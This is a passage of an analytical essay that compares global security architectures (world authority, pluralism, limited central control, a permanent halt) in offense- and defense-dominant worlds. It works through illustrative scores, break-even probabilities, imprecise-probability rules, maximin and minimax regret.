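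C could be run by a group instead of one ruler. Herd himself thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, and that it would be much better if the public directed the group. But democracy would not remove the danger. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" because they would have nowhere else to go. It also argues that voters, who already know too little about national politics, would understand even less of what a world government does.

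Other writers regard a lasting world tyranny as a catastrophe comparable to extinction. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia", in which humanity survives but loses its chance of a good future, as an existential risk. *Stable totalitarianism*, a forum overview, describes millions or billions of people trapped with very little hope of recovery as an outcome as bad as extinction or worse.

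The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2008), estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He admits that this is partly guesswork. C's score depends on the chance of tyranny given a world authority, whereas Caplan's figure also counts the futures in which no world authority arises. If the chance of a world authority arising in that time were 20 percent (an invented figure), his 5 percent would imply a 25 percent chance of tyranny given C, since a world tyranny needs a world authority. That is not far from the one in three behind the score of 60.

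The usual reasons for thinking such a regime unlikely are also weak under C. 80,000 Hours notes that a totalitarian regime would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. *Stable totalitarianism* observes that no state has come close to such domination. But C would deliberately create that domination and remove outside competition, for the sake of safety.

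Most past totalitarian regimes lasted no more than a few decades. Caplan (Econlib, 2005) argues that this is because they depend on finding loyal successors, and contact with freer countries demoralizes the candidates. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese live fairly normal lives and began moving toward a market economy. Under C, candidates would have no freer countries to compare with their own.

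If tyranny is worse than extinction, 0 is too high a score for it. Suppose it scores −100, as far below 0 as the best future is above it. With the same one-in-three chance of tyranny, the value of life under C falls from 60 to about 27, and C scores about 20 in O and 24 in D.

Tyranny could also lower C's chance of preventing devastation. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who want to destroy civilization. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković worries about a vicious circle in which global policing radicalizes people and their attacks then justify more policing.

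Suppose that all of C's risk in O comes from independent attackers and that harsh rule doubles their number. The chance of avoiding devastation would fall from 75 percent to 0.75², or about 56 percent, and C would score 34, just below H. Ćirković's evidence for this effect is thin. He relies on a novel and general studies of totalitarianism, and gives no count of the people such regimes have radicalized. He also accepts that something like Bostrom's Panopticon might be necessary if we are unlucky. Still, the effect is plausible enough that we should treat C's 75 percent as dependent on how the authority behaves.

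### How bad is pluralism when offense dominates?

P's score of 10 in O is generous over a long enough period, though it looks harsh. A 10 percent chance of surviving a century corresponds to a risk of about 2.3 percent a year. If that risk continued for a second century, the chance of surviving both would be 1 percent. So the score can stay at 10 only if the danger eventually fades, perhaps because people spread out so widely that no single attack can reach them all.

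The score counts devastation as 0, with no allowance for recovery, although Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the death of 15 percent of the world's population, is far short of permanent ruin. Europe lost a larger share of its people to the Black Death and recovered. If one in five devastated civilizations recovered completely, P in O would score 28 instead of 10, and C would rise only from 45 to 48. P is therefore much less dangerous if recovery is common. The table leaves out recovery because survivors in an offense-dominant world would still know how to build the weapon, or would learn again.

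The traditional view in international relations is that stronger offense makes a world of independent states worse. James Fearon's 1995 paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, credits Robert Jervis with the most thorough version of this argument, which holds that easier attack makes rivalry fiercer and war more likely. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by R. Daniel Bressler, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, disputes this view. In their model, outcomes are worst when the offense-defense balance is in the middle of its range, so a shift toward offense can sometimes improve them.

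In each period, two identical states choose their level of arms and then decide whether to attack. A war eliminates the loser, and the winner takes everything and never needs arms again. If the attacker has arms *a* and the defender has arms *d*, the attacker wins with probability *ma* / (*ma* + *d*), where *m* is the offense-defense balance. With equal arms, the attacker's chance is 25 percent when *m* is 1/3, 50 percent when *m* is 1 and 75 percent when *m* is 3.

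To keep the peace, each state must arm heavily enough that attacking it isn't worthwhile. This costs more as *m* rises, so peace gets steadily worse until states can no longer afford enough arms and war follows. So far the model is consistent with Jervis. But once *m* is above 1, further increases make war less costly in two ways.

- **States spend less on arms.** When striking first largely decides the war, extra weapons add little. Starting from equal forces, 10 percent more arms raises the attacker's chance of winning by about 2.4 percentage points when *m* is 1, but by only 0.8 when *m* is 10.
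- **Wars end sooner.** The model treats a war as a series of operations, each of which ends in stalemate with probability 1 / (*m* + 1). The expected number of operations is therefore (*m* + 1) / *m*. That is 11 when *m* is 1/10, two when *m* is 1, and 1.1 when *m* is 10.

Bressler and his colleagues illustrate this with Napoleon. In 1806 he invaded Prussia, where conditions favored the attacker, with 160,000 men and took Berlin in 19 days. He later assembled 685,000 men to invade Russia, where conditions favored the defender, and lost most of them. Their best example of the benefits of offense is Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century because castles were hard to take. Siege cannon and permanent armies then let three leaders unify the country, and the long peace of the Edo period followed.

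This result raises P's score in O only a little, because the benefit comes largely from one side winning. Japan became peaceful when it stopped being pluralistic. In the model, P leads through violence to something like C. Suppose somebody has a 30 percent chance of conquering the world before it is devastated, and the conqueror's rule is worth C's 45. P in O would then score 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 10, or about 20, before subtracting the harm done by the war.

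That cost could be enormous. The result holds only if winning is worth the cost of the war. Let *c* be that cost, *γ* the value of the issues in dispute (which the states split equally in peace), *μ* the value of ruling the loser's territory, and *δ* the weight states give to the future. If *c* is greater than *γ*/2 + *δμ*, neither state attacks, even if it is certain to win. Bressler and his colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition. They think nuclear weapons may have created it for much of the world today, which would be good news if AI or cyberweapons strengthen offense.

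But the condition only deters attackers who care about what they would lose by attacking, and the model leaves out Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. A single conquest can't end that danger either, because new attackers keep appearing.

Bressler and his colleagues deny that their result supports uniting the whole world by force, and they prefer voluntary federation to conquest wherever possible. Their model leaves out personal liberty, and they warn that consolidation can entrench a bad regime. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* had not been peer reviewed when its second version appeared in October 2024.

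The model is more useful for the D column. In a D world, the balance between great powers could still be close to equal, which is the model's worst case. P's score of 95 in D assumes that defense is also strong between states. If it isn't, the chance of avoiding devastation might be 80 percent and the value of the future 85, which would lower P's score to 68, below H's.

### When evaluators disagree

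People who accept every argument above could still fill in the table differently. For example, three evaluators might disagree only about life under C, while all scoring a decent authority at 90.

| Evaluator | Chance of tyranny under C | Value of tyranny | Value of life under C | C in O | C in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 5% | 0 | about 86 | 64 | 78 |
| Baseline | 33% | 0 | 60 | 45 | 55 |
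| Pessimist | 33% | −100 | about 27 | 20 | 24 |

For the optimist, C is the best option in O, ahead of X, which scores 60, and almost as good as H in D. For the pessimist, H beats C in both worlds (35 against 20, and 80 against 24), so the pessimist has no reason to choose C while H is available. The pessimist might also lower H's scores, since a limited authority could grow into an unlimited one, but the scores would have to fall a long way to change this.

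Averaging the three tables hides a disagreement, because C would be rejected outright under one of them. C's averages are 43 in O and 52 in D, almost the same as the baseline, which makes the tables appear to agree.

It is better to keep several tables and apply every decision rule to each. If the same option wins on all the tables, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If different options win, the evaluators at least know which cell to argue about. A single evaluator who is unsure of the scores should do the same, because a change of a few points can change which option wins under a rule.

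Everyone should use the same two outcomes for 0 and 100, and allow scores below 0, so that their tables can be compared. If the pessimist avoids negative numbers by setting tyranny at 0 and keeping the best future at 100, permanent devastation becomes 50 and P's score in O rises from 10 to 55. Anyone comparing the tables would then think the pessimist had changed their opinion of P, when only the scale has changed.

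Even a shared scale assumes some agreement about what makes a future valuable. *Democratising Risk* objects that defining existential risk as a loss of value ties the subject to one group's values. It recommends studying the risks separately from the ethics of extinction and from the question of which forms of society are good or bad. A decision table cannot fully separate them, because a choice between C and P is partly a choice between forms of society. But evaluators can publish the two factors behind each score, the chance of avoiding devastation and the value of the future, and let readers substitute their own values.

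Publishing the chance of tyranny separately would also show which disagreements evidence could settle. The optimist and the baseline evaluator disagree about how often an authority without rivals turns tyrannical, and research on institutions might bring them closer. The baseline evaluator and the pessimist agree on that chance and differ only over whether permanent tyranny is worse than extinction.

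## Checking whether probabilities settle the choice

Probabilities may settle the choice even though nobody can give a trustworthy probability that the world is offense-dominant. Sometimes the same option is better at every probability a sensible person could defend, so no special decision rule is needed. Checking for this is quick, so it makes sense to do it first.

### Break-even probabilities

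Let *p* be the probability of an offense-dominant world (O), so that 1 − *p* is the probability of a defense-dominant one (D). An option's expected score is its score in O times *p*, plus its score in D times 1 − *p*. Centralized security (C) scores 45 in O and 55 in D in the illustrative table, so its expected score is 45*p* + 55(1 − *p*), or 55 − 10*p*. The same calculation for all four options gives:

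- Centralized security (C): 55 − 10*p*
- Pluralistic security (P): 95 − 85*p*
- Limited central control (H): 80 − 45*p*
- Permanent halt (X): 20 + 40*p*

Two options break even at the value of *p* where their expected scores are equal. For P and H, 95 − 85*p* = 80 − 45*p*, so 40*p* = 15 and *p* = 0.375. For H and C, 80 − 45*p* = 55 − 10*p*, so 35*p* = 25 and *p* is about 0.714. Leaving X aside, P is best when *p* is below 0.375, H is best between 0.375 and 0.714, and C is best above 0.714. If H is not available, perhaps because nobody can build a limited authority that stays limited, P and C break even at about 0.533.

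Adding X changes the top of the range, where X overtakes H at about 0.706, just before C would have, so C is never the best of the four. This result is fragile, because C would be best between 0.694 and 0.714 if it scored 46 in O instead of 45. People who think a permanent halt is unworkable can drop X, in which case C overtakes H at 0.714.

| Probability of O | C | P | H | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
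| 0.2 | 53 | **78** | 71 | 28 |
| 0.3 | 52 | **69.5** | 66.5 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 51 | 61 | **62** | 36 |
| 0.6 | 49 | 44 | **53** | 44 |
| 0.8 | 47 | 27 | 44 | **52** |

If every defensible value of *p* falls within one band, the choice is settled. Someone who puts *p* at 0.1 and someone who puts it at 0.3 disagree by a factor of three, but on these scores both should choose P. Small errors in *p* near a break-even point also do little harm. At 0.4, for example, choosing P instead of H loses only one point.

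The bands depend on the scores, so they differ between evaluators. The optimist about life under C, who gives C 64 in O and 78 in D, should choose P if *p* is below about 0.24 and C if it is higher, so H is never best. If *p* is known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.6, the optimist should therefore choose C, but the baseline evaluator would be undecided between P and H.

If the choice affects the offense-defense balance, each option needs its own probability of offense dominance. With the earlier invented figures, if that probability is 50 percent under P and 10 percent under C, P's expected score is 52.5 and C's is 54. H would beat both if its probability were below about 58 percent. If the probability were 50 percent under both P and C, P would lead C by 52.5 to 50.

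### The case for a best guess

If the defensible probabilities fall on both sides of a break-even point, the philosopher John Broome would still use a single probability. He was writing about climate change, where the evidence also leaves many probabilities open. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) reports his advice to make a best guess, maximize expected value, and "do your best with probabilities and values". Someone whose best guess is 0.3 should then choose P, which has the higher expected value (69.5 against 66.5).

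This approach has the advantage of taking unlikely disasters seriously. In *A Small Chance of Disaster*, Broome (2013) notes that a fire extinguisher can be worth buying even though the house probably won't burn down, and he criticizes climate scientists for concentrating on the most likely outcomes. Their most likely values for the eventual warming from a doubling of greenhouse gases tended to be between 1 and 3°C, but more than half of the published distributions gave warming of more than 6.7°C a chance above 5 percent. Considering only the more likely world would be the same mistake here. If *p* is 0.3, the world is probably defense-dominant, and P beats H by 15 points in that world, but including the less likely world cuts the lead to 3.

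Broome also thinks expected value theory has better foundations than its rivals. It follows from axioms about consistent preferences, for example that anyone who prefers H to P and P to C should prefer H to C. In *Valuing Policies in Response to Climate Change* (1999), he points out that these axioms also apply without objective probabilities, so the lack of good statistics is no reason to abandon them. He admits that this justification can be disputed, but thinks the theory is closer to the truth than the alternatives.

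A single number is also easy to communicate and criticize. A commenter on the forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* suggests stating one probability and how sensitive it is to changes before trying anything more complicated. Here that might be "0.3, but it could easily move by 0.2, and my choice changes at 0.375". This is much more useful than 0.3 alone, though it doesn't settle which option to choose.

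In *Climate Matters*, Broome (2012) qualifies his own advice by saying that expected value theory can rarely help with uncertainty about value, because most theories of value have no common unit. Averaging them would be like averaging a distance and a speed. A best guess can therefore deal with disagreement about how likely C is to become a tyranny, but it may not work for disagreement about whether permanent tyranny is worse than extinction.

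### The objection to a best guess

Mogensen and Thorstad think the main worry about Broome's advice is that an option can be best on one guess and catastrophic on another that the evidence equally allows. Suppose the evidence allows both 0.3 and 0.6. At 0.3, the chance of ending in devastation is about 30 percent for P and 22 percent for H. At 0.6, it is about 56 percent for P and 38 percent for H. Choosing P because of the best guess gains 3 points if 0.3 is right and loses 9 if 0.6 is right.

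A defender of Broome can reasonably reply that if 0.6 deserves as much weight as 0.3, then 0.3 was a poor best guess. The average of the two is 0.45, at which H is best. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss the statistician Leonard Savage's general point that anyone who assigns probabilities to the possible probabilities ends up with a single number. For example, giving equal weight to every value between 0.2 and 0.6 yields 0.4, at which H beats P by one point.

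So the objection works only if the evidence doesn't support any particular weights either. Defenders of imprecise probability, who represent a belief by a set of probabilities instead of one, think it often doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* quotes the philosopher Mark Kaplan, who accuses the orthodox view of "false precision". People who have to name a number may say 0.8 without having a reason for that exact number. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, argues that reflection cannot make up for missing information, so a probability can stay imprecise until new information arrives.

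Heal and Millner (2015) say that climate scientists routinely represent what they know by a set of probability distributions. Each distribution is a consistent estimate given some model of the climate, but there is no fully objective way to pick the right model. Heal and Millner add that people understand the science better than any other part of the climate problem, including long-run technological change. The mature offense-defense balance depends on that kind of change, so there is at least as much reason to use a set of distributions for that balance.

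None of this refutes Broome, because people have to choose, and a choice between P and H can always be described as if it came from some value of *p*. But the objection shows that a 3-point lead at 0.3 is a weak reason to accept a much greater chance of devastation at 0.6.

### Choosing with a range

Suppose, again for illustration, that the evidence allows any value of *p* from 0.2 to 0.6. The range includes the break-even point between P and H, so the first test doesn't settle the choice. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for such cases.

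The most cautious of them is Γ-maximin, which chooses the option whose lowest expected score is highest. C, P and H all score lowest at a probability of 0.6, with 49, 44 and 53. X scores lowest at 0.2, with 28. The rule therefore picks H. This rule is less pessimistic than looking only at each option's worse world, because D still has at least a 40 percent chance. With no information, the range would run from 0 to 1 and the two approaches would be the same.

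Other rules are more permissive and can leave several options open:

- **E-admissibility** allows an option if it is best on at least one admissible value of *p*. It allows P, which is best up to 0.375, and H, which is best from there to 0.6. C and X are never best within the range.
- **Maximality** allows an option unless some single rival beats it on every admissible value. H beats C throughout the range, by between 4 and 18 points, and beats X by between 9 and 43. Neither P nor H always beats the other, so both remain.

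The two permissive rules, E-admissibility and maximality, agree here, but they can disagree when there are more than two options. Troffaes gives an example with a coin that has between a 28 and a 70 percent chance of landing heads. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, and a second pays the reverse. A third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a fourth pays 2.35 either way. E-admissibility excludes the fourth bet because it is not the best at any admissible probability. Maximality allows it because no single other bet has a higher expected payoff at every admissible probability, and Γ-maximin selects it. But choosing at random between the second bet, with a 20 percent chance, and the third, with an 80 percent chance, gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which is more than the fourth bet's 2.35.

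C would be in the same position if the range ran from 0.2 to 0.8. Γ-maximin would choose C, whose lowest expected score would be 47, against 44 for H, 28 for X and 27 for P. Maximality would allow C, but E-admissibility would exclude it, because at every value of *p* at least one of P, H and X has a higher expected score. A lottery with a 59 percent chance of H and a 41 percent chance of X would have a higher expected score than C in both worlds. Few people would want to choose their form of government by lottery, so the lottery is a weaker argument against C than against the bet.

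Mogensen and Thorstad criticize all of these rules. They imagine a committee in which each member holds one of the admissible probabilities. Under Γ-maximin, only the most pessimistic member's view counts. Suppose a fifth option scored 54 in both worlds. Γ-maximin would favor it over H, whose lowest expected score is 53, even though almost the whole committee, every member with a value of *p* from 0.2 to about 0.58, would expect H to do better.

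The permissive rules have the opposite fault, since one favorable member is enough to keep an option on the list. They allow P because it is best when *p* is below 0.375, however badly it does at 0.6. They therefore don't answer the objection to Broome's best guess, and only rule out the claim that P is the single right choice. Counting how many values of *p* favor each option would take the other members into account, but then someone has to decide how much weight each value gets.

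### What the range adds and where it is arbitrary

This check mainly helps a civilization exclude some options without agreeing on an exact value of *p*. On the baseline scores, everyone who accepts a range of 0.2 to 0.6 can drop C and X and concentrate on P and H. They can then investigate whether *p* is above or below 0.375.

New evidence can then settle the choice. Suppose people observe something, such as cheap defenses against a whole class of pathogens, that is three times as likely in a defense-dominant world as in an offense-dominant one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of O fall to a third of what they were. A probability of 0.2 becomes about 0.08, and one of 0.6 becomes about 0.33. The whole range now lies below 0.375, so P is best.

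A range from 0 to 1 would not have moved, because someone who starts at 0 or at 1 stays there whatever they observe, and the values in between still fill the whole interval. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this problem "belief inertia". People therefore have to rule out some probabilities at the start, since claiming complete ignorance would prevent them from ever learning which world they are in.

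Troffaes points out that as the range narrows, the permissive rules can only remove options from the list, whereas Γ-maximin can switch from one option to another. If the range narrowed from 0.2–0.6 to 0.2–0.35, the permissive rules would drop H and keep P, while Γ-maximin would switch from H to P. This matters if the first choice is hard to reverse, because a civilization may have built the institutions for H before the evidence arrives.

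The obvious objection is that if nobody can justify a probability of 0.4, nobody can justify a range of 0.2 to 0.6 either. One could treat the endpoints as uncertain too, but that uncertainty would need limits of its own, and so on. The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that we should stop at a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia's practical answer is to make the model only as complicated as the problem requires.

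That answer is adequate here as long as the endpoints are not close to a break-even point. With the lower end at 0.2, Γ-maximin picks H for any upper end between 0.375 and 0.714. The permissive rules give the same result for any upper end between 0.375 and about 0.706, so it makes no difference whether people say 0.55 or 0.65. But if the upper end were 0.75, Γ-maximin would pick C, by 47.5 to 46.25 over H. Someone who wants a world authority could therefore get the rule to pick one by stretching the range a little. To prevent this, people should agree on the range before they calculate the break-even points, and report what would happen if the ends moved.

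A series of decisions raises a further problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga illustrated with two bets on a coin. In an invented example, a civilization considers two programs, one after the other. The first gains 12 points in O and loses 10 in D, and the second does the reverse. With *p* between 0.2 and 0.6, the first has an expected value between −5.6 and 3.2 points, and the second between −1.2 and 7.6. Since either expected value may be negative, the permissive rules allow the civilization to reject both programs, even though together they would gain 2 points in either world.

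Elga concluded that probabilities should be single numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he later acknowledged that at least one kind of rule for imprecise probabilities forbids refusing both bets, though critics say this rule gives odd results elsewhere. For a civilization, the practical remedy is to evaluate related programs together. A pathogen inspectorate that helps mainly in O might look too expensive on its own, but be worth having alongside a program that helps mainly in D.

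## Choosing by worst case and by greatest regret

People who refuse to give even a range of probabilities for an offense-dominant world (O) can still choose, because several decision rules need only the scores in the table. The four best known are maximin, the equal-probability rule, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret. They do not all lead to the same choice on the illustrative scores.

### Worst cases, averages and optimism

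*Maximin*, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950, picks the option whose worst score is highest. Centralized security (C), pluralistic security (P) and limited central control (H) all do worst in O, where they score 45, 10 and 35, so maximin picks C. According to *Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski 2019), Wald thought the rule reasonable when the chooser has no probability distribution.

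Maximin ignores the scores in a defense-dominant world (D), because C, P and H each score higher there than any of them does in an offense-dominant world (O). *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) points out that this is a serious fault if one world is bad whatever anyone does. Suppose O is nearly hopeless, and C scores 12 there, P 10 and H 11. Maximin still picks C, which scores 2 points more than P in O but 40 fewer in D.

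*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) identifies a related gap in the theory behind maximin. The usual axioms lead to maximin only if the outcomes possible in different worlds overlap in value. If everything that could happen in one world is worse than everything that could happen in the other, the same axioms also allow the chooser to consider only the better world. The permanent halt (X) provides some overlap here, because it scores 60 in O and 20 in D.

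The *equal-probability rule*, or Laplace rule, treats every world as equally likely and picks the option with the highest average. H averages 57.5, P 52.5 and C 50, so the rule picks H. Its weakness is that the result depends on how many worlds the table lists. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives an example in which splitting one world into two identical ones reverses the ranking. Here, if analysts divided D into worlds where vaccines stop pathogens and worlds where clean air does, with the same scores in both, the probability of O would fall from a half to a third. P would then beat H by 66.7 to 65 without any new evidence.

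The *Hurwicz rule*, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst scores. If *w* is the weight on the best score, the three options get:

- C: 55*w* + 45(1 − *w*), or 45 + 10*w*
- P: 95*w* + 10(1 − *w*), or 10 + 85*w*
- H: 80*w* + 35(1 − *w*), or 35 + 45*w*

C ranks first if *w* is below about 0.286, H from there to 0.625, and P above 0.625. These cutoffs are 1 minus the earlier break-even probabilities, because all three options do best in D, so the weight on the best score acts like a probability of D. But the weight describes the chooser's optimism, so evidence can't correct it as it can correct a probability.

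With more than two worlds, the Hurwicz rule also ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. An option that scores 90 in nine worlds and 10 in the tenth ties with one that scores 10 in nine worlds and 90 in the tenth. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* shows that any rule that satisfies a few seemingly harmless axioms must behave this way. Its author likes Hurwicz's approach but has come to think the focus on extremes is too restrictive.

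### Minimax regret

In 1951 Savage proposed comparing options by their *regret* instead of their outcomes. An option's regret in a given world is the best score any available option gets in that world minus the option's own score. *Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret across all worlds is smallest.

With only C and P on the list, the best available score is 45 in O and 95 in D. C has no regret in O and a regret of 95 − 55 = 40 in D. P has a regret of 45 − 10 = 35 in O and none in D. Minimax regret picks P because its largest regret is 35, compared with 40 for C. P's 10 in O is a much lower score than C's 55 in D, but it is closer to the best available score in its state. Maximin picks C from the same scores because it compares only the lowest score of each option, which is 45 for C and 10 for P. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that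 people sometimes confuse the two rules, which agree only in special cases.

Adding H makes H the winner by a wide margin:

| Option | Regret in O | Regret in D | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| P | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| H | 10 | 15 | **15** |

If C and P are the only options, the calculation reduces to comparing two regrets. Centralization's is 40 points, in D (P's score there minus C's), and pluralism's is 35 points, in O (C's score there minus P's). The rule selects pluralism because its regret is smaller.

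That is the same as picking the architecture with the higher total score, 105 for P and 100 for C. So with two options and two worlds, minimax regret always picks the same option as the equal-probability rule. Someone who adopts it to avoid naming a probability still chooses as if the chance of O were 50 percent.

The choice of P over C is also fragile, because raising both of C's scores by more than 2.5 points reverses it. Valuing life under C at more than 63 instead of 60 would be enough, which is a small change when the plausible values run from 40 to 85. H's lead is much less fragile, since H could lose almost 20 points in both worlds and still rank first.

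However, minimax regret doesn't settle the disagreement about life under C. For the optimist, who scores C at 64 in O and 78 in D, the largest regrets are 17 for C, 29 for H and 54 for P, so C wins. For the pessimist, who scores C at 20 in O and 24 in D, they are 71 for C, 15 for H and 25 for P, so H wins.

The main advantage of minimax regret over maximin is that it depends only on the differences between options within each world. Suppose analysts decide they have been too gloomy about offense-dominant worlds and add 40 points to every score in that column. The gaps between options in each world don't change, so every regret stays the same. Maximin, however, switches from C to H, because C's worst score is now 55 and H's is 75. Anderson and Zachary find this useful in planning, since the costs that a scenario imposes whatever anyone decides are often the hardest to estimate. Using minimax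 regret still means assuming that a point lost in O matters as much as a point lost in D.

They also compared the two rules by simulation, with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. Choosing by regret led to a slightly lower average cost (0.329) than choosing by the worst cost (0.343). But when the scenarios are known to be equally likely, the equal-probability rule would do at least as well on average as either.

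### Four worlds instead of two

If the choice of architecture affects the offense-defense balance, the comparison between C and P needs the four worlds set out earlier.

| World | Score of C | Score of P | Regret of C | Regret of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O under both | 45 | 10 | 0 | 35 |
| D under both | 55 | 95 | 40 | 0 |
| O only under P | 55 | 10 | 0 | 45 |
| O only under C | 45 | 95 | 50 | 0 |

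The largest regrets rise to 50 for C and 45 for P, so P is still the minimax-regret choice. But C's 50 comes from the world where a single authority neglects its defenses, which had a probability of 2 percent in the earlier illustration. If analysts exclude that world as too far-fetched, C's largest regret falls to 40 and C becomes the choice.

Anderson and Zachary consider this a general weakness of minimax rules. Planners avoid choosing arbitrary probabilities, but their answer depends on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Under certain conditions, a decision about *n* continuous quantities depends on at most *n* + 1 scenarios, however many the planners include. So if a civilization were choosing how much central control to have, measured on a single scale, its choice could depend on only two scenarios.

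H's result in the four worlds depends on a judgment about how well it would defend itself. If its independent members keep their defenses varied, H scores 80 in the world where offense dominates only under C, and its regret is at most 20 in every world. If H shared the authority's neglect, it would score 35 in that world, with a regret of 60, and would no longer be chosen.

### When an unchosen option changes the choice

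The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice even when nobody would choose the new option. Suppose the list contains only C and P, and someone adds X. The best available score in O rises from 45 to 60, which changes the regrets:

| Option | Regret in O | Regret in D | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 15 | 40 | **40** |
| P | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| X | 0 | 75 | 75 |

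Adding X reverses the ranking of C and P, so C is now the choice, even though X is the worst of the three by this rule.

This violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that adding an option should not affect the choice unless the new option could itself be chosen. Maximin satisfies the principle because an option's worst score does not depend on the other options.

With all four options, H still has the smallest maximum regret, at 25, against 40 for C, 50 for P and 75 for X. But if X scored more than 75 in O instead of 60, H's regret in O would exceed C's 40 in D, and C would become the minimax regret choice.

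This makes the rule open to manipulation. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the best in some scenario, somebody can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitably designed alternative. They worry about firms doing this when a public planner chooses between their projects. Here, a government that wanted C could propose an imaginary halt that scores 80 in O and 0 in D. Adding it to C, P and H would raise H's largest regret to 45 and leave C's at 40.

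A government that wanted P could not do the same. The proof requires an alternative whose score can be as high as the manipulator likes, but the scores here stop at 100. P can never beat H, because any option that raises H's regret in O raises P's by the same amount, and H's regret in D cannot exceed 20. The risk on this table is therefore manipulation in favor of centralization.

### Milnor's axioms

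In *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND memorandum, the mathematician John Milnor listed properties that a good rule might have and worked out which of the four rules have them. The table gives the main properties.

| Axiom | What it requires | Rules that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule ranks all the options on a list, without cycles | None |
| Symmetry | The names of the options and worlds don't matter | None |
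| Domination | An option that is better in every world ranks higher | None |
| Row adjunction | Adding an option doesn't change how the others rank | Minimax regret |
| Column duplication | Listing a world twice changes nothing | Equal probability |
| Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every score in one world changes nothing | Maximin, Hurwicz |
| Convexity | A fair lottery between two equally ranked options is at least as good as either | Hurwicz, unless all the weight is on the worst case |

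Row adjunction is Milnor's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Each rule breaks at least one axiom, so the choice of rule depends on which axiom matters least. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) restates Milnor's theorem that the equal-probability rule is the only one that satisfies ordering, symmetry, domination, row adjunction and column linearity.

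TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, favors the equal-probability rule on the grounds that row adjunction is particularly important and column duplication is not important at all. (The slides also claim that all the rules obey column duplication, which Gustafsson's example disproves.) That preference is hard to accept here because the division into O and D is coarse, many finer divisions would be just as natural, and splitting D in two is enough to change the rule's choice from H to P.

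Stoye (2011) found that the axiom separating minimax regret from maximin is *independence*. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that negotiations will fail and the civilization will end up with X whatever it decides. Since the decision matters only if the negotiations succeed, the risk of failure should not affect it. The regrets between C, P and H all halve, so minimax regret still picks H. Under maximin, C's scores become 52.5 in O and 37.5 in D, and H's become 47.5 and 50, so the risk of failure changes the choice from C to H.

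### Replies to the objection

Defenders of minimax regret can point out that no rule escapes all such problems. Gustafsson proves this with three options, here called J, K and L:

| Option | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| K | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| L | 2 | 2 | 1 |

J scores the same in worlds 2 and 3, and so does K. If splitting a world should make no difference, we can merge these two worlds when comparing only J and K. J then scores 2 and 1 and K scores 1 and 2, so they must rank equally. K and L must also rank equally, because swapping worlds 1 and 3 turns one into the other. It follows that J and L must rank equally. But L is better than J in world 2 and just as good in the other worlds, so it should rank higher. No rule can therefore satisfy all of these assumptions. Minimax regret and maximin both fail to rank L above J, because all three options have a largest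 regret of 1 and a worst score of 1. The equal-probability rule ranks L above J, but it also ranks K above J, which violates the assumption about splitting worlds.

Anderson and Zachary prove a narrower result that is a bigger problem for people who want to use regret and keep independence of irrelevant alternatives. Any rule that satisfies this independence condition and is based on a continuous function of the regrets is equivalent to maximizing expected value under some set of probabilities. People who refuse to assign probabilities therefore can't fix minimax regret just by choosing a different continuous function of the regrets.

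Another reply is that the violation is limited. Regrets depend only on the best score in each world, so a new option can change the ranking of the others only if it is the best in at least one world. That is why adding H left the regrets of C and P unchanged. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a condition like this instead of the full principle to characterize a version of minimax regret.

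Minimax regret is immune to ordinary decoys, because adding an option that is worse than another in every world never changes the regrets of the other options. Such decoys do work on people. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) describes an experiment in which 36 percent of people took a good pen when offered the choice of it or $6, and 46 percent took it when the offer also included an uglier pen.

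One can also deny that X is irrelevant. If a halt would score 60 in an offense-dominant world, a civilization that chose P could have had 50 more points there, and it seems reasonable to count that difference against P. This reply works only for feasible options, not for an imaginary halt that scores 80, so people need to agree on which options are feasible before they calculate regrets.

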